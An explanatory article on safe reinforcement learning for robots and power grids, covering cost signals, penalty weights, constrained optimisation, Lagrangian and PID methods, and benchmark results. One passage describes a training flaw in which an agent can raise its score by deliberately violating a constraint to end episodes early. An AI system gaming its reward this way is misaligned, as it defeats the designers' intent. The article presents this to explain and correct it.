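# Safety preferences and task performance in reinforcement learning for power grids and robots

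## Why reward and safety can pull apart in physical systems

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called an agent, acts on a system, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many trials, it shifts towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward. That is usually harmless in a video game, but in a robot or an electricity network the highest-scoring behaviour may damage equipment. For example, a robot can save time by cutting a corner too close to a table, and a grid controller can avoid wasting wind power by loading a line beyond its rating. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to make agents follow rules against such behaviour, and they often ask how much those rules reduce performance.

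### A robot and a small grid

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that restarts the agent in situations where it broke a rule. They used a wheeled robot that has to drive to one goal after another among obstacles, without a map. At each step, the agent receives a state of 22 numbers, which give the relative position of the goal and a sparse set of laser distance readings. It responds with an action, which consists of a forward speed and a turning speed. The reward is positive when the step has brought the robot closer to the goal and negative when the robot has moved away.

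The power network comes from *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021), where it serves as an introductory problem for researchers who know little about power systems. It has six buses, the points where lines and devices connect, and seven devices: three groups of consumers, a solar generator, a wind generator, a battery, and a fossil-fuel generator that covers any shortfall or absorbs any surplus. The state is a list of 18 numbers: the power flowing in or out of each device, the charge of the battery, the most that sun and wind could deliver at that moment, and the time of day. Every fifteen minutes the agent sets six numbers, including the battery's power and a cap on the output of each renewable generator, known as curtailment. The reward is the negative of the sum of two terms: the energy lost during the step, and a heavy penalty if a line carries more than its rating or a voltage leaves its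 permitted band. Energy that the battery feeds back into the grid counts as a negative loss, so the reward can rise above zero while the battery discharges.

A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the return, which is the total reward over time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Henry and Ernst set it to 0.995, so a reward one day (96 steps) ahead keeps about 62% of its value. The grid agent needs a high γ because the benefit of an action can come hours after its penalty. Charging the battery on a windy night counts as an energy loss, but between eight and eleven in the morning the stored energy prevents a garage full of electric cars from overloading the line that feeds it.

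To discover that gain, an agent has to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. García and Fernández (2015) pointed out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is. A robot can learn from a random speed command in the middle of an empty room, but the same command half a metre from a wall may cause a collision.

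### Rules that stand apart from the task

Marzari and colleagues use the term behavioural preference for a rule about how the agent should behave, separate from its task, such as "avoid collisions" or "stay below this speed". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had earlier illustrated the need for such rules with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They added that an agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

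To train an agent to follow a safety preference, or merely to count how often it violates one, the designer needs a second number besides the reward. This cost signal is often 1 for a step with a violation and 0 for any other step. The accumulated cost is its sum over an episode (one run from a starting state to an end). Someone still has to decide what counts as a violation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several competing definitions of a safe agent. One requires that the agent never reach a state that people have labelled unsafe, and a 0-or-1 cost signal is a way to record those labels. Another requires that the agent can always get back to the states it has visited, so that its errors are reversible.

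Training usually uses expected return and expected cost, which are averages over many possible runs and can hide a disastrous one. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first, even though its worst run yields only 44 + 2γ, while the second policy's worst run still yields 310 + 2γ. So even a reward that counts every kind of damage can favour a policy with rare and severe failures.

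### When the reward pays for the violation

How much a safety preference reduces task performance depends on how violating it relates to the task. The conflict is clearest in simulated running robots, a common test in the field, where the agent earns reward for distance covered but the preference caps its speed.

Suppose a runner earns one point per metre, an episode lasts 100 seconds and the speed limit is 3 metres per second. The best policy within the limit earns 300 points. A policy that always runs at 5 metres per second earns 500 points and accumulates a cost of 100, one for each second above the limit. Each second of running at 5 instead of 3 metres per second therefore adds two points and one unit of cost. No training method can recover those extra points for a runner that obeys the limit, because they come from breaking it. Successful safety training should therefore produce a lower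 return than speeding would, and Marzari and colleagues caution that readers could easily misunderstand the lower returns of their speed-limited runners.

The robot also gains reward by breaking the vase instead of going around it, but much less, because it saves only a second or two. It would lose almost no reward by obeying the rule, yet without the rule it breaks the vase nearly every time. The reward earned by a violation is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

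### When the violation spoils the task

A robot that collides also loses time. Suppose the direct route to a goal takes 50 steps, but on 40% of trips the robot hits something and needs another 60 steps to free itself. The average trip then takes 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 74 steps, while a collision-free detour takes 60. In an episode of 500 steps, the robot reaches about 6.8 goals with 2.7 collisions on the direct route, and 8.3 goals with none on the detour. Avoiding collisions is part of navigating well, and an agent that maximised its return perfectly would take the detour even without a stated preference. Agents still in training do not yet do so, and a preference could help them find the detour sooner. Marzari and colleagues give this account of their navigation task, where more collisions went with lower returns.

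However, the detour is better for the task only if its extra steps are fewer than the chance of a collision multiplied by the recovery time. If the robot can free itself in 20 steps, the direct trip averages 58 steps and the robot reaches more goals by taking it, with 8.6 goals and 3.4 collisions per episode. Making a robot sturdier, so that it recovers faster from collisions, can therefore make the less safe route the more rewarding one. This calculation leaves out any harm to the people or furniture the robot hits.

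### When some cost comes with the task

Electricity networks add a complication that neither robot has, because the agent is penalized for energy losses that it cannot fully avoid while the grid serves its customers. Henry and Ernst count three kinds of loss: leakage in lines and transformers, losses in the battery, and renewable power that the agent curtails. Lines lose energy whenever they carry current, and a battery with 90% efficiency in each direction returns 8.1 of every 10 units it draws. On a windy night with little demand, the agent has to curtail the wind generator to keep the lines from overheating, which increases its penalty for lost energy.

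The preprint of the Marzari paper, *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024), describes the grid preference as covering both energy losses and operating limits. It notes that an agent cannot solve the task without incurring some penalty for losses, so no working policy can score zero. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest score a working policy could achieve.

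Henry and Ernst observe that staying within line and voltage limits often takes priority over saving energy, because a breach can damage equipment or cause an outage. Their reward gives a breach a weight of 1,000 relative to lost energy. They concede that a large weight keeps violations small but does not guarantee that there will be none. If the whole network collapses, the agent receives a one-off reward of −20,000. This equals the discounted total of an endless run of the worst ordinary steps, so no energy saving can make a collapse worthwhile.

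### The Pareto frontier

Every possible policy can be plotted as a point on a chart, with accumulated cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which return cannot rise without cost rising too. For the runner, it is a straight line from 300 points at cost 0 to 500 points at cost 100. A runner that keeps to 2 metres per second earns 200 points at cost 0, which puts it below the line because it could gain another 100 points without breaking the limit.

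In the navigation example above, the robot has only two routes. With the long recovery time, the detour reaches more goals with fewer collisions than the direct route, so it is the only policy on the frontier. Both routes are on the frontier when the recovery time is short, and choosing between them means judging how many collisions an extra goal is worth. In the grid, if energy losses count as cost, every policy on the frontier has a cost above zero.

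A policy can become safer without losing return only if it is below the frontier. A runner on the frontier must give up return to lower its cost, while a badly trained one that speeds half the time and still often falls over can improve on both. When a new method lowers cost and raises return together, the older policy was therefore below the frontier, and the result doesn't show how much return a policy on the frontier would have to give up to lower its cost. Gu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a designer's choice of cost bound, where a bound of zero may lead to poor reward and a loose one may not ensure safety.

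The charts that Marzari and colleagues present as Pareto frontiers show the average reward and cost at the end of training for the four algorithms in each comparison. Nobody can plot every policy that a neural network could represent, so better policies may exist that none of the four algorithms found.

### What "without sacrificing performance" can mean

Researchers often report that a method adds safety at no loss of performance, but what this means depends on how they measure performance. The strictest measure is equal return. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts a policy to safety preferences and reports over 60% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures, with the original reward behaviour intact. A policy can become safer at equal return if it was not already earning the maximum or if violations earn nothing in its task, but this is impossible for the runner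 that already earns its maximum return by speeding.

Equal task success is a looser standard, and often the one designers care about. It is met if the runner still runs, the robot reaches as many goals and the grid still supplies its consumers. The runner that slows from 5 to 3 metres per second loses 40% of its return, but it loses nothing its owners value if they wanted a machine that runs forward at a permitted speed. The weakness of this standard is that someone has to define success separately from the reward, and a lenient definition can hide any loss.

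The remaining measure is learning speed, or sample efficiency, which is how much a method achieves from a given number of interactions with the environment. Two robots may both end up reaching eight goals per episode, one after a million steps and the other after three million. Henry and Ernst trained their grid agents for three million steps. At fifteen minutes a step, that is about 86 years of grid operation, which is practical only in a simulator. When an agent must learn on real equipment, slow learning can rule out a method no matter how good its final policy would be.

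### Violations while the agent learns

Slow learning also affects safety, because an agent that takes longer to learn to avoid obstacles has more time to hit them. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and the safer agent in one phase can be the less safe one in the other. Suppose one agent collides 5,000 times in training and never again, while another collides 200 times in training and then once in every hundred trips after deployment. The first agent is the safer choice if training takes place in a simulator, but on a real robot it would probably have destroyed the robot before it finished learning. The safety of the finished policy and the violations committed during training are therefore separate quantities, and a chart of policies at the end of training shows only the former.

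García and Fernández describe the winning entry in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which did well on both reward and safety. The task was to control a helicopter, and the organisers judged performance after learning. The winning method began with several neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. This sped up the search for a good policy and indirectly reduced the damage done during learning. Crashes carried large negative rewards, so a high score already implied few crashes. Safety violations therefore hurt task performance, as they did for the robot with the long recovery time.

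Safe exploration is the effort to keep the learning process itself from doing harm. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández studied how to avoid, or at least minimise, damage from exploration, and tested an algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Their 2015 survey divided existing methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores.

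Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They described a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre, such as gaining altitude, that overrides the policy whenever the machine comes too close to the ground. They wrote that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in so many ways that they thought it unlikely anyone could hard-code a defence against each. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later examined the problem through two accidents from the development of self-driving cars and drew attention to the role of people. In both cases, US investigators attributed the probable cause more to inadequate safety measures around the system than to its technical failures.

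## Stating the preference: penalties, cost signals and learned costs

Designers who cannot hard-code a defence against every failure can still make failures expensive during training. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates the preference:

training reward = task reward − w × cost

Here the cost is the 0-or-1 cost signal, and the weight w is the number of points of task reward deducted for each violation. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because it still maximises a single number. The simulated grid uses this method, with a weight of 1,000 for a breach of line or voltage limits. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, most researchers tune such weights by hand or with an automated search, then fix them before training.

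### Two routes and one weight

Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points but leads to one violation in 20% of runs, or a slow route, which earns 7 points with no violations. With a penalty of w per violation, the fast route scores 10 − 0.2w on average and the slow route scores 7. The two are equal at w = 15. An agent that maximises its average score always takes the fast route if the penalty is below 15 and the slow route if it is above, so raising the penalty changes the agent's choice only if the increase crosses 15.

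Suppose the designer will accept violations in at most 10% of runs. The slow route complies but earns less than it could. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run and goes fast on heads has violations in exactly 10% of runs and earns 8.5 on average, the most these two routes allow under the limit. No penalty makes this behaviour the single best choice. An agent that goes fast with probability p scores 7 + p(3 − 0.2w), which is highest at p = 1 when w is below 15 and at p = 0 when w is above 15. At w = 15 every p scores 7, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss to going fast every time.

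The speed-limited runner from the previous section has the same problem, with the switch at a weight of 2.

An operator may not want a robot that chooses its route by coin toss, and might prefer a third route that always carries a 10% risk. If that route earns 9 points, any penalty between 10 and 20 makes it the best choice. If it earns only 8, no penalty makes it the best choice. At w = 15, for example, it scores 6.5 and the other two score 7. The 8-point route is still the best single route within the limit, since it earns more than the slow one. But on a chart of return against cost, it lies below the straight line joining the other two, and a fixed weight can never select a point below such a line.

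### Problems that no fixed weight solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal example in which an agent patrols three places, a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. The solution is to choose at random, with equal probability, between the two moves available at each place, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each.

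If the designer instead gives one point for each step at base and a fixed number of points for each step in a region, the agent never has a reason to behave this way. When both regions are worth less than one point, the agent spends half its time at base, which is the most it can, and has too little time left for two regions that each need a third. When one region is worth more than one point and more than the other region, the agent stays there permanently. When all three places are worth one point, every policy earns the same.

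The right weight exists, but it does not determine which policy the agent follows. In the two-route example, the designer can credit the agent for the 10% of violations that the limit allows, so that the best available score becomes the larger of 10 − 0.2w and 7, plus 0.1w. This total is lowest at w = 15, where it equals 8.5, the return of the coin-tossing agent. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rely on a general theorem of this kind, under which the penalised problem has, at the right weights, the same optimal value as the problem with limits. However, a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, while a problem with limits often requires chance. At the right weights, several policies therefore tie, and some of them break the limits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by adjusting the weights while the agent operates, so that it switches between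 policies and meets the limits on average.

Fixed weights work in some problems. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) restate a classical result for convex problems, where the average of two solutions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. In such problems, the right weight makes the constrained solution optimal for the penalised problem too. They point out that deep learning problems are rarely convex and that nobody knows the right weight in advance.

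### The search for a weight

Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard it can be to find a suitable penalty weight on a small classification task. They required the classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave averages of 75% or more. The weight that came closest to 70% met the requirement with 74% accuracy, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training reached 70% with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

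Their classifier is not a reinforcement learning agent, so this is only indirect evidence for robots and grids. It trained in about five seconds, so 20 attempts took little time, whereas each attempt with the grid agents of the previous section would take another three million steps.

It is also harder to hold designers to a penalty weight than to a limit. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is a claim others can check, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. In the two-route example, lowering the weight from 16 to 14 raises the share of runs with violations from zero to a fifth. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, which have no clear threshold. Energy losses in a grid are a good candidate. A power line's rating is already a threshold, so by their argument, it is better treated as a limit.

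A penalty proportional to the excess over a limit avoids much of this criticism. If the designer of the two-route robot penalises violations beyond the permitted 10% in this way, any weight above 15 makes the coin toss the best policy. By contrast, *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. With a squared penalty of weight w, the two-route robot would exceed its limit by 7.5/w, so reducing the violation rate to 11% takes a weight of 750, and reducing it to 10.1% takes 7,500. Weights that large can make training noisy and the agent overly cautious, according to *CSPO*.

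Penalising the excess also requires an estimate of the average violation rate over many runs, because a single run cannot show whether the robot is over its limit. Designers also don't usually know how large the weight has to be. Calculating the figure of 15 requires knowing the reward and risk of both routes, which the agent is supposed to learn. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that researchers have made training with penalties more stable by raising the difficulty in stages, but that this does not give an explicit lower bound for the weights.

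### The risk that a penalty accepts

A penalty that sounds severe can still permit a lot of risk. Suppose a self-driving car scores 10 points for completing a trip, −20 for a trip that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving has a higher expected score than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in three ends in a crash.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, and the researchers say it should not be judged by real-world standards. All eight research groups that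 told them how they had designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. This checks how one trained agent behaves, but not how much risk the reward would allow in a different one.

Those reward functions date from 2021 or earlier, but designers still combine many hand-set weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists more than a dozen weights, including 5 for a collision, 3.5 for unnecessary idling, 1.2 for leaving the road and 1/90 for pointing in the wrong direction. Because only their relative sizes matter, changing one weight also changes the effect of all the others.

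### Penalties that lead the agent to give up

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that simply raising the collision penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive well. Early in training the agent crashes often, so under a heavy penalty its best available choice is to stay still. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the driving improves.

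The problem is worst before the agent first succeeds at its task, because the task reward then provides nothing to learn from and the penalty is often the only signal left. In the experiments of *RLVP* (2026), a penalty without any reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every repetition. *RLVP* recommends pairing the penalty with a credit for complying with the rule. Agents without that credit learned to comply more slowly and less stably.

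Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports older experiments on three tasks from SafeLife, a collection of grid puzzles in which an agent can accidentally disrupt nearby cell patterns. Each task penalizes the agent for these side effects. In the pattern-removal task, small penalty weights all gave similar performance and safety. Above a weight of roughly 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero, because the agent had stopped pursuing the task.

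The two-route robot also switches abruptly, but it always ends up on one of two sensible routes. With the SafeLife agents, some intermediate weights made both performance and safety worse. If an agent optimised its score perfectly, a higher weight would never increase its side effects, so the drop in safety must come at least partly from the training.

The other two tasks went no better. Weights & Biases scored each agent by this formula:

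score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

In the pattern-creation task, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. In the navigation task, larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but no penalty weight reliably led the agent to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. A larger penalty only makes avoiding side effects a higher priority, and the agent also had to learn to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

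A penalty can even encourage a violation if violations end the episode. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this flaw in a training method that treats violations as a chance of early termination. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for its task and loses three for the power its joints use. It loses two points overall with every further step, so it can improve its total by violating a constraint to end the episode early. The remedy is to make every reward term zero or positive, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use, so that ending early always loses some reward. The simulated grid instead avoids the problem with a large one-off penalty for a collapse.

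### Preferences from examples

All of these methods need a cost signal, and for some preferences nobody has written one. In driving, for example, Verma and colleagues note that people can more easily say which of two trips was safer than give each trip a precise safety score. Their method, PREFINE, starts with a policy that already performs well and adjusts it using 100 recorded runs that are preferred, with high reward and low cost, and 20 that are dispreferred, with high cost. The agent does not act in the environment during this adjustment, so it commits no violations at this stage.

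PREFINE adapts a technique for training language models on human preferences, which compares a better and a worse answer to the same question. Recorded runs rarely pass through exactly the same state, so such pairs are hard to find. For each state s in a preferred run, PREFINE therefore takes the recorded action as the better one, a⁺, and draws an action from the current policy as the worse one, a⁻. In a dispreferred run, the recorded action is a⁻ and the policy's own action is a⁺. Training then increases the difference

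Δ = log[π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s)] − log[π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s)]

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The difference grows when the policy becomes more likely than the original to choose a⁺, or less likely to choose a⁻. An extra term, which applies only to preferred runs, rewards the policy for imitating the recorded action. Its purpose is to preserve performance.

The labels are crude, because the policy's own action may be at least as safe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues rely on the imitation term to limit the damage from such errors. Their test was also easier than the motivation suggests, because they sorted the runs by the benchmark's numerical cost instead of having people compare them. The experiment therefore shows what PREFINE can do with consistent labels, and human judgements may be less consistent.

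PREFINE reduced the average cost of existing policies from 5.65 to 0.36 across 12 simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that 1 marks the limit. The original policies exceeded the limit on every task, while the adjusted policies exceeded it on only one, in which a car drives in circles. The average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, a drop of about a quarter.

That is a good trade-off, but it does not support the claim that the original reward behaviour stays intact. Only the four-legged "ant" runner kept all of its reward, at 0.93, while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13. Evidently, a policy that stays within the speed limit can earn as much on that task as one that exceeds it. The rolling ball's reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable if the original policy earned part of its reward by violating the preference.

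PREFINE still looks much better than CPQ, a competing method that penalises unsafe actions as though they were unfamiliar ones. CPQ stayed within the cost limit on 10 of the 12 tasks, but its average reward was only 0.15, and in one car task it was negative. PREFINE had a similar problem when Verma and colleagues removed its imitation term. Cost fell further than with the full method, but the return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. Simply imitating the 100 preferred runs produced an average reward of 0.57, but costs exceeded the limit on half the tasks.

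### Preferences from demonstrations

Sometimes the designer has only examples of correct behaviour. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 runs per task in which a person steered a simulated robot by keyboard without any violations. Their agent, SafeQIL, learns from these runs and from its own practice. It observes the task reward but not the cost signal.

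SafeQIL uses familiarity as a substitute for safety. A second network estimates the probability φ that a state could have come from the demonstrations. The agent learns mainly from the task reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones a penalty of log φ largely replaces that reward. The penalty is zero when φ is 1 and becomes steeply negative as φ approaches 0. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one, so that a large but uncertain reward does not lead it to depart from what the person did. However, an unfamiliar state may be safe, in which case the agent avoids it for no benefit.

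The comparison included an agent with no safety preference, which used the standard algorithm SAC, and VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint from the demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | SAC, no preference | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
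| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost on all four tasks, by between 30% and 92%. It kept 46% of the unconstrained agent's reward on the circling task and 19% on the goal task, but its reward was negative on the other two. Papadopoulos and Vouros say that VICRL's performance collapsed completely on the button task and that SafeQIL avoided such a collapse. SafeQIL did lose less reward than VICRL, but with a reward of −3.8 it was not doing the task either. Its cost on that task also varied widely, averaging 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

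The human results show that safety did not require these losses. On the goal, button and pushing tasks, the person earned more reward than SafeQIL with no violations. On the pushing task, the person earned five times as much as the unconstrained agent, so that agent was far below the Pareto frontier. SafeQIL's losses on these three tasks came mostly from failing to learn a safe policy that the person had shown was possible. Only the circling task fits the usual trade-off, since SafeQIL earned slightly more than the person but had some violations.

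In a test where the demonstrations did not directly influence the agent's value estimates, the agent was again safer but useless at the task. On the goal task, its cost fell from 34.2 to 8.4 and its reward fell from 5.3 to −3.7.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, the results of nearly every method generally became worse. They suspect that the person's driving style changed over several days of recording, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. If so, demonstrations would have to be consistent as well as safe for an agent to infer the preference behind them.

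## Cost limits and strict priorities

A designer who has a cost signal can set a limit on acceptable cost instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a violation. The training algorithm then looks for a penalty weight that keeps the agent within that limit.

### The constrained problem

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a reinforcement learning task by its states, its actions, its reward and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost signal and a cost limit d:

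maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected accumulated cost, usually discounted like the return. A problem can have several cost signals, each with its own limit. For the two-route robot, J_C is the share of runs with a violation and d is 0.1, so the solution is the coin toss, with a return of 8.5.

Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can meet a limit of 25 per episode even if every tenth episode has a cost of 200 and the others have none. Gu and colleagues list stricter forms of constraint. One requires the accumulated cost to stay under the limit with at least a given probability, and this agent would violate it if that probability were 95%. Others restrict every step. Most CMDP methods nevertheless work with accumulated cost.

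### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which combines return and cost into one number:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, does the job of the penalty weight, but the algorithm changes it during training. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the algorithm measures the average cost.
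2. The algorithm adds η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a fixed step size. If the result is negative, it sets λ to zero.
3. The algorithm updates the policy to raise the return minus λ times the cost.

The multiplier therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. Any standard learning algorithm can carry out the third step, and researchers often use PPO or TRPO, which improve a policy through small, bounded updates. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods are the dominant approach to safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment.

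Suppose the two-route robot starts with λ = 0.5 and a step size of 10, and always takes the route that scores better at the current λ. At first that is the fast route, which has a violation rate of 20%. This is 10 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 10 × 0.1 = 1 per round. After 15 rounds λ reaches 15.5 and the robot switches to the slow route. Its violation rate drops to zero, λ falls back to 14.5, and the robot takes the fast route again. From then on λ alternates between 14.5 and 15.5.

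Averaged over these rounds, the robot has violations in 10% of runs and earns 8.5 points, the same as with the coin toss. But in each round its policy is either always fast or always slow, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy might get a robot with twice the permitted violation rate.

### Overshoot

A neural network cannot switch routes in one round. Suppose instead that the robot can change its probability of going fast by at most 10 percentage points per round. When λ first passes 15, the robot is still going fast every time, so λ keeps rising until the violation rate has fallen to the limit, and peaks at 17.5. Because λ is still well above 15, the robot continues to shift towards the slow route and eventually stops taking the fast one. The same overshoot then happens in the other direction, with λ falling to 12.5 before it rises again.

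This cycle repeats every 20 rounds. The average violation rate is still 10%, but the rate in individual rounds ranges from zero to 20% and exceeds the limit in 9 of every 20. The robot also exceeds the limit in each of the first 19 rounds, while λ climbs from its low starting value and the robot begins to respond. A higher starting value would shorten this phase, but the designer would need to know roughly what the right weight is to choose one.

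Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated overshoot as a problem of control engineering. They pointed out that the plain update behaves like integral control, which responds to the sum of all past errors. Engineers often steady such systems by adding a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The combination is called PID control. Applied to the multiplier, it gives:

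λ = K_P × (present excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

The designer chooses the three constants. In the two-route example, the plain update corresponds to K_I = 10 with the other two at zero. Setting K_P to 20 makes λ respond as soon as the violation rate starts to fall, rather than only after it drops below the limit. With this change, λ peaks at about 16, and the robot settles into going fast in 40% to 60% of runs, which keeps its violation rate between 8% and 12%.

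### Updates that try to stay within the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, is designed to keep every update within the cost limit, whereas a Lagrangian agent exceeds the limit and then corrects itself. It builds on TRPO, which considers only new policies close to the current one, a set called the trust region. CPO searches this region for the policy with the highest return whose cost is within the limit. If no policy in the region complies, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as possible and ignores the reward.

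Recovery steps can trap an agent in a poor policy. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give an example with a cost limit of zero. The agent earns a reward by entering a second state, where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The best policy is to enter and then take the safe action. An agent that still sometimes takes the unsafe action can lower its expected cost by taking the safe action more often or by entering less often. CPO never makes entering more likely, because that would raise the expected cost of the current policy. An agent that initially enters 30% of the time can therefore never earn more than 30% of the available return.

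### What the benchmarks showed

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. In its navigation tasks, a robot with laser distance sensors must reach goals, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. Higher levels contain more hazards. A team led by Jiaming Ji extended the collection in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, adding tasks where running or swimming robots must stay below a speed limit. A common cost limit in these benchmarks is 25 per episode.

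The original Safety Gym experiments found that simple Lagrangian methods could compete with more elaborate ones. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark, also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. Methods derived from CPO kept their reward close to that of an unconstrained agent but were less safe, particularly on tasks with many variables. On robot arms, however, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task at all.

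Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared an automatic multiplier with the best fixed one on four navigation tasks. To find the best fixed multiplier for each task, they trained agents with 25 different values, ten times each, which took 250 runs of ten million steps per run. The best value rose with task difficulty at first but dropped for the hardest task, so the results gave no general rule for choosing it.

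The automatic multiplier matched the best fixed weight on the circle and goal tasks and earned a higher return on the button and push tasks. The push agents had not fully converged, so their advantage is less certain. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gains to λ starting close to zero, which lets the agent learn to earn reward first and correct its behaviour to meet the limit later. This resembles the advice of Knox and colleagues to start with a small penalty and let it grow. The low starting λ also means that the agent violates its preference freely early in training, when an agent with a fixed weight is more cautious.

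Spoor and colleagues also varied the cost limit and found that return rose almost linearly with the permitted cost. On these tasks, then, each equal tightening of the limit lowers return by roughly the same amount, as it does for the speeding runner. They could not tell whether this pattern comes from the way the benchmark defines its rewards and costs.

### Did PID control solve the problem?

Stooke and colleagues reported what were then the best results on Safety Gym, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* describes PID control as a solution to oscillation near the limit. Later comparisons are less favourable. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain multiplier with one that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. The table gives the highest return each agent reached within the limit, followed by the share of training time it spent above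 the limit after first meeting it.

| Task | Plain multiplier | Proportional and integral control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 / 44.7% | 47.8 / 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 / 47.3% | never met the limit |
| Button | 5.2 / 24.4% | 4.2 / 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 / 20.8% | 3.6 / 2.2% |

The control terms made the multiplier steadier, but the agents were clearly safer on only two of the four tasks. Spoor and colleagues used one set of constants for every task, so better tuning might have helped on the goal task. But if the method needed new constants for each task, it would lose some of its advantage over a hand-tuned penalty.

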